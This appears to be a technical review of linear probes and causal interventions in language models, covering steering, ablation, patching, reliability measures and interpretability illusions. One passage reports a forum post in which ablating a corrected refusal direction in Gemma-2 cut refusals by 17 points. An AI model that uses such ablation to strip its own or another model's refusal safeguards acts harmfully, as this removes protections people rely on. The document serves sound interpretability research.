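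But at step 1,000, the typical component in the same model was only 0.038, so the same push was about 26 times that size. The early effects in the wrong direction might come from moving activations far outside their normal range. A fixed push is therefore a poor way to compare early and late training.

The measurements also lack a positive control, a direction known to affect the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the study's noise floor, based on the typical effect of a random push, was 0.0328 logits, twice the largest average effect along any probe direction in the study. Under Xun's rule, an effect below the noise floor is unresolved. If a push of this size along even the best possible direction moved the answer by only a few hundredths of a logit, the experiment could not tell a useful direction from a useless one. The preprint reports that stronger pushes made no difference,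 but it does not list their strengths.

Even a convincing null result would apply only to the probe's direction. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probe was also accurate without affecting the output, while another direction in the same model did affect it. The Pythia models may use the information along a direction that the probes did not find. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same pattern at a smaller magnitude. A rule set in advance limited the result to "weak" support because there were only two sizes.

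### When the probe and the answer disagree

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a probe's answer is often the opposite of the model's output. The main test uses 80 Yes/No questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

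On 30 pairs of ordinary questions that swapped cause and effect, removing a direction associated with the answer at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B erased 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the answer direction does influence the output. But changing only the activation's position along it improved accuracy on the questions that contradict common sense by at most 2.5 percentage points. The information may affect the output on ordinary questions but have too little influence when common sense favours the opposite answer.

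Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching commonsense question had a larger effect, correcting 24 of 42 wrong answers. However, answering Yes or No at random would correct about 21.

The large gap between the probe and the output may also come partly from the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the labels in their main test partly match the format of the question, and they rely more on a controlled set that separates causes from mere correlations. There was no gap on that set, because both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were right on every question. When the researchers left two groups of questions out of the probe's training, the probe classified only 8.3% of one group correctly, while the model answered all of that group correctly. A probe can therefore miss information that drives an answer, as well as detect information that doesn't drive it.

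The answer format also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 on the Yes/No question, but 0.988 when choosing between two causal diagrams labelled A and B. A margin test on Yes/No answers could therefore suggest that the model ignores information that it readily uses in a multiple-choice question.

### Catching errors that confidence misses

Information that the model does not use can still help an outside observer judge whether its answer is right. Suppose that $x_2 = 0.3$ in the two-copy example, so the model gives the positive answer. Given $x_2$ alone, that answer has a 70% chance of being right. If a probe also finds that $x_1 = -0.5$ and the noise terms are independent, the chance falls to 39%. The probe helps catch a likely error because it reads a copy that does not affect the output.

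*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), another single-author preprint, looks for information of this kind. Its probes predict the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A probe could do this from the model's confidence alone, so the study controls for the probability of the top token and the length of the activation vector. These controls lowered the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2 model, and removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation across 14 models.

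Most of what the probes detected was therefore already visible in the output. To check the rest, the study trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, and also controlled for its predictions. A correlation of 0.140 remained in GPT-2. The probe had detected information in a middle layer that this network could not recover from the final layer, although a better predictor might recover more.

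The correlation that remained after the first two controls varied widely between models. It was 0.263 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 0.091 in a Llama model of the same size. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer scored about 0.10, while six Pythia models with other designs scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael attributes the difference in Pythia to architecture. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size, scored 0.313 and 0.093. Training must therefore matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

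Carmichael also reports that a probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of answers and caught about one in eight of the errors missed by a monitor based on output confidence. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because flagging 20% of answers at random would catch about one in five of those errors. The controlled correlations are better evidence that the probes add something, but they do not show what the model uses. The preprint defines its measure as what a linear probe can extract.

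### Predicting activations from several properties

Encoding probes address part of the problem by reversing the direction of prediction. An encoding probe uses several properties at once to predict the activation. Shen and colleagues fit a ridge regression with all the properties, then leave one out, refit the regression and measure how much worse it reconstructs the activations. Their measure is the unexplained variance:

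$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{\text{squared prediction errors}}{\text{total variation in the activations}}$$

If leaving a property out raises this number on new data, the property contributes to the activations beyond what the others explain. This puts different properties on the same scale and credits each correlated property only with what it adds to the others. In the four-example case above, the class label explains 80% of the variance in the first entry and none in the second, so an encoding probe would separate the entries that the maximum-margin probe combined.

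In the speech model wav2vec2, the speaker was easier to decode than the speech sound, but speech sounds contributed more to the activations. After the model was trained to identify speakers, its upper layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from these layers, even though the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation. In the text model BERT, grammatical properties improved the reconstruction even when the regression already included word identity, so grammar is not decodable just as a side effect of recognising words.

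These rankings depend on how the researchers describe each property, since a long, detailed set of features can explain more variance than a short one. The regression also misses nonlinear relationships and any property the researchers leave out. A property that explains little variance may still strongly affect the answer, because later layers can amplify a small component.

An encoding probe could improve the margin test in the two-copy example. The evidence $s$ leaves 20% of the variance in each entry unexplained. If the shared noise comes entirely from sarcasm, adding a measure of sarcasm reduces the unexplained share to 8%, so the researcher would know to control for sarcasm in the margin test. With both $s$ and sarcasm fixed, the correlation between the two margins would fall from 0.60 to 0. But the encoding probe gives the same results for $x_1$ and $x_2$, because both entries respond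 to the same properties by the same amount. Shen and colleagues note that the method remains observational, so it cannot show which entry the model uses.

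## How do interventions test whether a representation is used?

To find out which of the two copies the model uses, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and measure how the output changes. Four operations are common. In the formulas below, $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the changed activation that later layers receive, and $v$ is a unit vector, usually a probe's weight vector divided by its length.

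| Operation | New activation | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h' = h + \varepsilon v$ | Extra signal along $v$ is enough to move the output |
| Directional ablation | $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | The output depended on the component along $v$ |
| Patching | $h' = h_{\mathrm{pair}}$ | This layer and position carry a difference between two inputs that matters for the answer |
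| Class-mean replacement | $h' = h + \big((m_B - h) \cdot v\big)\,v$ | A value along $v$ typical of class B is enough to produce B's answer |

The activation $h_{\mathrm{pair}}$ comes from a second input that differs only in the property of interest, such as a sentence about Toronto instead of Chicago. In the last row, $m_B$ is the average activation for class B. The formula sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to match that of $m_B$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

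Ablation sets the component to zero, which can be an abnormal value. If the component normally lies between 10 and 12, the output may change only because zero is so far outside that range. Replacing the component with its average over all inputs avoids this. Patching uses an activation that the model produced on another input, but it carries over every difference between the two inputs, so it is better at showing where the relevant information is than what the information is.

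Marks and Tegmark used patching in this way before they trained their truth probes. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, at each layer and position, and recorded the difference in log probability between TRUE and FALSE. Three groups of activations affected this difference, located at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last position before the answer. The first group probably encodes the city and the last encodes the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the middle group.

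Steering and ablation can disagree when several features carry the same signal. Ablating one feature leaves the others in place, so ablation understates that feature's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind an assistant's personas, relies on steering for this reason, since redundancy does not hide the effect of adding signal. However, a large enough push can change the output even along a direction that hardly varies in normal use, whereas ablation tests the component that the model itself computed.

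### How large a push an answer needs

For a small push, the effect depends on the gradient of the output margin. Let $M(h)$ be the output margin and $g$ its gradient, which lists how fast $M$ changes as each entry of $h$ increases. Then

$$M(h + \varepsilon v) \approx M(h) + \varepsilon\,(v \cdot g)$$

The answer flips when the margin crosses zero, so the push has to have a size of about

$$|\varepsilon| = \frac{|M(h)|}{|v \cdot g|}$$

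If $v \cdot g$ is 2, an answer with an output margin of 6 needs a push of 3 to flip, and one with a margin of 0.5 needs a push of 0.25. Among inputs with similar gradients, those nearest the output boundary need the smallest push.

Interventions can test whether a probe measures the evidence behind a model's answer. If it does, changing the answer should take a smaller intervention on inputs with small probe margins than on inputs with large ones. This pattern is expected only if the probe margin follows the output margin.

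The required push also depends on the direction. It is smallest when $v$ points along $g$, where it equals $|M|/\|g\|$. Gemou and colleagues used this value as a flat-boundary approximation to distance. For a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, $|v \cdot g|$ is typically about $\|g\|/64$, so the push must be about 64 times the minimum.

Measuring an intervention's effect in probabilities makes uncertain answers look even easier to move. Adding 1 to the output margin raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A steering success rate can therefore vary with the model's confidence even when the effect on the logits is constant.

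Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested a related prediction on written reasoning. They had Llama-3.2 3B answer multiple-choice questions step by step. At each token of a response, they substituted alternative tokens and let the model finish many times, which gave the probability of each final answer from that point on. To steer towards an answer, they took the average activation from 500 texts that ended in that answer and subtracted the average from 500 texts that ended in another. They added this vector from a given token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that gave the target answer, minus the share expected without steering.

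In the main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the question is what profit or loss it makes at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote "loss". Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that word and almost never after it. Across token positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the model's probability of giving the correct answer without steering, both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64.

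The gradient argument predicts this result for a push of fixed size, but the study is not a clean test of it. The study correlated success with the probability of the target answer, which is not quite the same as uncertainty. Once "loss" is in the text, later tokens can also depend on the word itself, so the gradient may have shrunk while the margin grew. Zur and colleagues also chose the four questions because the model was undecided about them.

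They also trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from the activation at each token. On ten questions, probes on Llama's own activations had an average error of 0.11, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect prediction. Probes on the activations of Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text, had an error of 0.19. Llama's activations may therefore contain information about its final answer that is not in the text. But Llama is also the larger model and may simply represent the text better.

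### Two copies, one of them unused

In the two-copy example, the output margin is $4x_2$, so its gradient is $(0, 4)$. With equally noisy copies, the probe's direction is $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Steering along $w$ moves the output margin by $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$ per unit. Ablating $w$ leaves

$$h' = \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2},\ \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}\right)$$

and an output margin of $2(x_2 - x_1) = 2(e_2 - e_1)$. The evidence $s$ has cancelled out. Inputs with $s = 1$ had an average output margin of 4 before the ablation and have an average of 0 after it.

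For example, all three interventions flip the answer for an input with activation $(1.3, 0.8)$ and an output margin of 3.2. Steering by −1.5 lowers the margin to −1.0. Ablation changes the activation to $(0.25, -0.25)$, which also gives a margin of −1.0. Class-mean replacement uses the average activation of inputs with negative evidence, about $(-0.8, -0.8)$, and changes the activation to $(-0.55, -1.05)$, which gives a margin of −4.2.

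So the probe's direction passes every test, although $x_1$ has no effect on the output. The tests show that the model uses something along $w$, but not that it uses everything the probe reads. If $x_1$ responded to descriptions of pain and $x_2$ to negative wording in general, a researcher who had trained the probe on pain would report that pain drives the answer, when only the negative wording does.

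A random control would not reveal the mistake. If the two entries belong to an activation with 4,096 entries, a random push of one unit typically moves the output margin by only $4/64 = 0.06$, while a push of the same size along $w$ moves it 45 times as far. Intervening on the copies separately would reveal it, since pushing $x_1$ leaves the margin unchanged and pushing $x_2$ moves it by 4. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which directions hold separate copies. The gradient offers a clue, because in this example it points entirely along $x_2$.

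### What a sound test reports

A steering result at a single strength is hard to interpret, so a sound test includes a dose-response curve, which plots the output margin at several strengths in both directions. Near zero strength, the curve should be roughly straight with a slope of $v \cdot g$, and reversing the push should reverse the effect. If pushing in either direction moves the margin the same way, the push is probably disrupting the model rather than giving it evidence.

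The doses also need a meaningful unit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) expresses them relative to the median activation length at the same layer. Steering along a truth direction was tested at four doses, the largest 8.6% of that length, and the response did not consistently rise or fall with the dose. The distance between the class averages along $v$ would be a more informative unit, because some concepts may normally move an activation by 1% of its length and others by 20%.

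A null result is informative only if the output could have changed. One of the models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* gave no truthful answers on the relevant trials even without steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase. With no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each dose, the underlying rate of truthful answers is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. An intervention can also change many answers without changing average accuracy, because a push towards "True" corrects some answers to true statements and makes some answers to false ones wrong.

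Strong interventions can produce the expected behaviour by damaging the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model towards fear in an emotion classification task. The share of "fear" answers rose from 5.4% without steering to 12.9%, 17.9% and 60.4% at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes, fell from 0.611 to 0.339 and 0.368 at the two larger strengths. Counting only "fear" answers would make the strongest steering look the most successful. For generated text, the equivalent check is whether the output is still coherent.

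In the same study, completely removing the components for three target emotions lowered the share of examples that the model recognised by 0.129, 0.086 and 0.057. The average for the other emotions changed by at most 0.019, and matched control removals had practically no effect. Most of the damage appeared only near complete removal, so partial removal would not have revealed it.

For steering, a matched random control is a random direction of the same length. A random direction is not enough for ablation, because activations usually have only a small component along it, so removing it changes very little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. In small models that keep track of a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd, these removals never lowered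 accuracy by more than 0.4%. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma used equal numbers of random and selected features, which does not guarantee that removing each set changed the activations by a similar amount.

Jiang also found a case in which activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating the probe's direction reduced a pretrained model's accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.02%. The ablation had removed almost nothing, so this small drop did not show that the model ignored the information.

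Researchers often intervene at the layer where the probe is most accurate, but that layer may be too late. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering multimodal models worked best at an earlier layer than the one where probe accuracy levelled off. The activations began to favour particular output words only after accuracy had levelled off. The paper explains the best steering layer as a compromise between how much information the model has already encoded and how many layers remain to amplify the intervention. This explanation predicted the best layer exactly in a Qwen model and to within one layer in Phi-4, but it failed for MiniCPM, where steering worked best at a late layer.

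A statistically significant probe may still be too weak for an intervention to work. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated one direction in each of three models, associated with capitulation (giving up an answer). Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although the weaker one had clearly beaten a control with shuffled labels. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Differences between the models could also explain these results. But a weak direction probably aligns only partly with whatever the model uses, so finding no effect when it is removed is poor evidence that the model does not use the concept.

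### Removing everything a probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, were among the first to remove a property from a model's representations and measure how its behaviour changed. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, it should predict them worse once the property is gone. A single ablation may leave other traces of the property, so they used iterative nullspace projection, which Kumar and colleagues later examined. This method repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They stopped when no linear probe did better than guessing the most common class.

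One study removed six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This accuracy was high because BERT could see the words it had to predict in this version of the task.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
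|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed those predictions. Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that BERT's last layer can hold information that a probe can read but that BERT does not need for predicting words.

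The random control weakens the evidence in the first row. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by almost 82. Both erasures removed 738 directions from activations with 768 entries, which destroys nearly everything in them. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the words from BERT, the method used 820 directions, more than the space contains, and the random control lowered accuracy by exactly as much. The evidence is much better for part of speech, where removal lowered accuracy by 44 points more than the control did in the 45-class version.

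A second control tested whether the method had removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the method had removed other useful information along with the grammatical relations.

Many later studies ablate only the probe's own direction. Jiang trained new probes on activations after this ablation, and they almost always recovered the original accuracy. On a bracket-counting task, the models lost nearly a third of their accuracy after the ablation, even though a new probe could read the count as well as before. The two-copy example shows how this can happen. If a probe reads only $x_2$, ablating its direction ruins the answer, but a new probe can still read the evidence from $x_1$. If the probe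 reads only $x_1$, ablation doesn't change the answer, because the model still uses the evidence in $x_2$.

Ablating a single direction tests whether the model is sensitive to one way of encoding the information. To test whether the model depends on the information itself, Jiang repeated the removal until linear probes could no longer detect it. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, but lost less than 3% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Some of these representations had appeared unused when Jiang ablated a single direction.

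### Which direction to push

The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of operation, as Marks and Tegmark showed with two probes. One uses logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the classes, and the other uses the difference in means, $m_{\mathrm{true}} - m_{\mathrm{false}}$.

The difference in means and the classifier's weights point in different directions when another feature overlaps with truth. Suppose truth shifts an activation along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, shifts it along $(1, 1)$. If the topic varies equally among true and false statements, it averages out, and the difference in means is $(1, 0)$. A good classifier must ignore the topic, so its weights are perpendicular to $(1, 1)$, which gives $(1, -1)$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation adds two units of truth and subtracts one unit of topic. The best direction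 for detecting a feature may therefore be a poor choice for changing it.

Marks and Tegmark's score for how far a direction moves the answer to a false statement is called the normalized indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^{*}_{\mathrm{false}} - D_{\mathrm{false}}}{D_{\mathrm{true}} - D_{\mathrm{false}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average of $P(\mathrm{TRUE}) - P(\mathrm{FALSE})$ and the star marks the steered runs. If $D$ is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for false ones after steering, the effect is 0.75. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and calculated the reverse effect.

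Across four sets of true and false statements, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and both directions of change, the difference in means had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. Most of the advantage was in the 13-billion-parameter model. In that model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference in means had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression. With either method, the 70-billion-parameter model almost completely switched to treating true statements as false.

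Part of the difference-in-means direction's advantage may come from the length of the vector added. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference in means, this gives the whole vector between the two averages, while for logistic regression it gives only that vector's projection onto the probe's direction. The projection is shorter unless the two directions coincide, and at an angle of 60° it is half as long. Both lengths are natural choices because they match the distance between true and false statements along their respective directions, but comparing vectors of equal length would show more clearly how much the direction itself matters.

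### Checking the intervention itself

An intervention can also fail to do what the researcher intended. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured completeness, the degree to which an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, the degree to which it leaves other properties alone. They measured both with validation probes, which they trained separately from the probes that guided the interventions.

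Their test sentences were like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the number of the subject, "boy", which determines the verb. The other property is the number of "keys", which should not matter. For an intervention that changes singular to plural, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(P, P^{*})$$

where $P$ is the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention, $P^{*}$ gives plural a probability of 1, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. An intervention that removes the property should leave the probe at 50%, so for two classes the formula becomes $c = 1 - 2\delta$, and the same reading of 0.9 gives a completeness of only 0.2. Selectivity compares the validation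 probe's probabilities for "keys" before and after the intervention. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either of them is low.

No method scored well on everything. In BERT's last layer, iterative nullspace projection had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes each activation across their boundaries instead of removing their directions. It had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Methods that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe had almost as high a completeness, but their selectivity was 0.40 or less. In layers 1 to 9, however, these methods were the most reliable.

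Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores poorly because it produces activations that correspond to no sentence. Swapping "boy" for "boys" changes the grammatical number, but no English noun lacks number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations without it. BERT's output layer was not trained on them either, which is a reason to prefer swaps to removals when testing a model's behaviour.

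They also report that more reliable interventions lowered BERT's accuracy more. This comparison is uneven between swaps and removals, because a perfect swap makes the model choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect removal leaves it guessing and right about half the time. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret when researchers compare different strengths of one method.

After an ablation, a validation probe can fail to detect a property that one of Jiang's refitted probes still detects. The validation probe stays fixed, like the rest of the model, so it tests whether a classifier trained on normal activations can still detect the property. The refitted probe tests whether any linear trace of the property remains.

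### Moving along the output's own gradient

A 2026 method dispenses with the probe that guides the intervention. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, follow the gradient of the output margin directly. After "The key", the model prefers "is" to "are". Their method, called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), repeatedly moves the activation in the direction that raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is":

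$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \nabla_h (z_{\mathrm{are}} - z_{\mathrm{is}})$$

In the last layer, this gradient is the difference $d$ between the output vectors of the two words. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a change of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the margin by at most $\varepsilon \|d\|$, and that moving along $d$ achieves this. Targeting only the logit of "are" is less efficient and can even lower the margin. If the output vector of "is" points in the same direction as that of "are" but is twice as long, a change that raises the logit of "are" raises the logit of "is" twice as much.

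On the same kind of verb sentences, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81 in Llama-3-8B, which gives a reliability of 0.87. AlterRep reached a reliability of 0.77, as did a version of HDMI that raised only the target word's logit. But on one set of sentences with a displaced subject, HDMI scored 0.63 and a gradient method guided by a probe scored 0.96.

These scores measure what validation probes read from the changed activation. HDMI changes the output by design, so a flipped verb is not evidence that the model uses grammatical number, but a change in the probe's reading is informative. This reverses the usual experiment, which moves the activation along the probe's direction and measures the output. For small changes, the results of both experiments depend on $w \cdot g$. In the two-copy example, HDMI would change only $x_2$. The reading of a validation probe that used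 only $x_1$ would not change, which correctly shows that the answer does not come from that copy.

Khorasani and colleagues also extended the method to text editing, using a gradient that takes into account several words ahead. When they asked for "was" to become "were" in "Today, he was upset", the model changed the earlier word too and wrote "Today, we were upset". When they changed "his own bag" to "her own bag", the model left "the boy" in place and began the next sentence with "She". They give examples of this kind but no overall measure of the generated text.

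### Ablation as a routine check

Researchers commonly check only that a direction detects a behaviour and can steer it. An informal forum post from 2026 proposes ablating the direction as well. Its author tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in four families of language models, and those that passed the first two checks often failed the ablation test. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. In Llama-3, removing the logistic regression direction for sycophancy had no effect, but removing the difference-in-means direction worked.

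The proposed explanation is that the difference in means picks up any feature that differs between the classes. In the example with truth and topic, the topic averaged out because it varied equally among true and false statements. If true statements had more of the topic feature, the difference in means would tilt towards $(1, 1)$, and ablating that direction might remove mostly topic. The protocol therefore also computes a corrected direction, after removing the direction along which activations vary most within each class. It keeps the original direction if the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the corrected one. In Gemma-2, ablating the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

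In 17 of 22 test cases, the protocol found a direction whose removal changed the behaviour. In the other 5, it raised an alarm. This is weaker support for the protocol than it appears, because the author chose the threshold of 0.80 using the same cases. The protocol's final step is also the ablation itself, so a direction whose removal does not change the behaviour always raises an alarm. The five alarms do not show that those models do not use the feature, since Jiang refitted probes and found that information usually survives the removal of a single direction.

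## When does an intervention mislead?

An intervention can produce a false positive by changing the answer through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. It can also produce a false negative, leaving the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the representation.

### Activations the model never produces

Researchers who steer or patch a model assume that the changed activation resembles one the model could have produced itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is often false. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, so that $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Patching the first entry of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, although each entry is within its normal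 range. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce unnatural activations for any shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

They found the same problem in practice with three common methods: patching along a difference in means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended.

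Some unnatural activations are harmless, because an abnormal value cannot affect the answer if no later layer uses that entry. But others can switch on a part of the network that is inactive on every natural input. In an example by Grant and colleagues, an activation with four entries feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The network answers A if the outputs sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference in means from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

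| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

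Adding the difference changes the classification of both B activations to A. The first change depends entirely on unit 3, which is off in every natural activation, so we can't learn from it how the network normally recognises class A.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. In this example, that point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which gives a sum of 0, so the answer no longer flips. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the flip, but the same correction also undoes the second flip, which used only unit 1. The corrected point is the average of the two A activations, and the network does not classify that average as A. They also suggest recording which units switch on, which is a more direct check.

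A patch's side effects may appear only in contexts that the experiment didn't test. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, to the network, which depends partly on a context value. Without the patch, a B activation produces C only when this value is above 1.25. After the patch, a value of 0.75 is enough for the first B activation to produce C. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not detect this change.

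One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations during the search for a direction. For each patch, Grant and colleagues average the natural activations that have the intended values, then penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a small artificial task, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of patches still produced the intended answer. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes left out of training. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. They acknowledge that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

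### A patch that opens a new pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a false positive that arises from combining two directions. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for sentences of type A and −1 for type B, but no later layer uses it. The second, $a_2$, is 0 for every sentence, but later layers add $4a_2$ to the output margin, so changing it would change the margin. The answer normally comes from another part of the model, which bypasses this activation and contributes 2 to the margin for type A and −2 for type B. The output margin is therefore $4a_2 + 2$ for type A and $4a_2 - 2$ for type B.

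A researcher now patches from an A sentence into a B sentence along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the B activation becomes

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The output margin rises from −2 to 2, exactly its value for type A. But patching along either entry alone has no effect, and neither does replacing the whole activation with $(1, 0)$, so the rise does not show that the patch found where the model stores the sentence type. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry disconnected and the second dormant. The patch gets its size from the first entry, which differs between the sentences, and affects the output through the second.

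Steering and ablation are just as misleading here. Steering the B activation by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ also gives $(0, 1)$. Ablating $v$ changes $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which makes the output margin 0 for both types. So $v$ separates the two types perfectly, adding it flips the answer, and removing it erases the answer, even though this activation does not influence the answer in a normal run.

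Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence mentioned two people and then repeated one of the names, and the model had to continue with the other name. The researchers wanted to know where the model represents the order of the names, so they used DAS to find one direction in an MLP layer that, according to earlier research, contributed little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A value above 100% means that the incorrect name had the higher logit on average after the patch.

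| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The residual stream intervention passed both checks, though its disconnected part was an approximation based on what three important attention heads read.

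MLP layers contain many disconnected directions, along which a change has no effect on the layer's output. This layer has at least 2,304 independent ones, because it has 3,072 internal entries but only 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose team had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for illusions can reject a genuine representation. They used a toy network from the original paper. An input $x$ produces three hidden entries, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, so the third entry carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of the third entry's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this retains only 20% of the effect. If $x$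 is 1 and the patch comes from a run with $x = 5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

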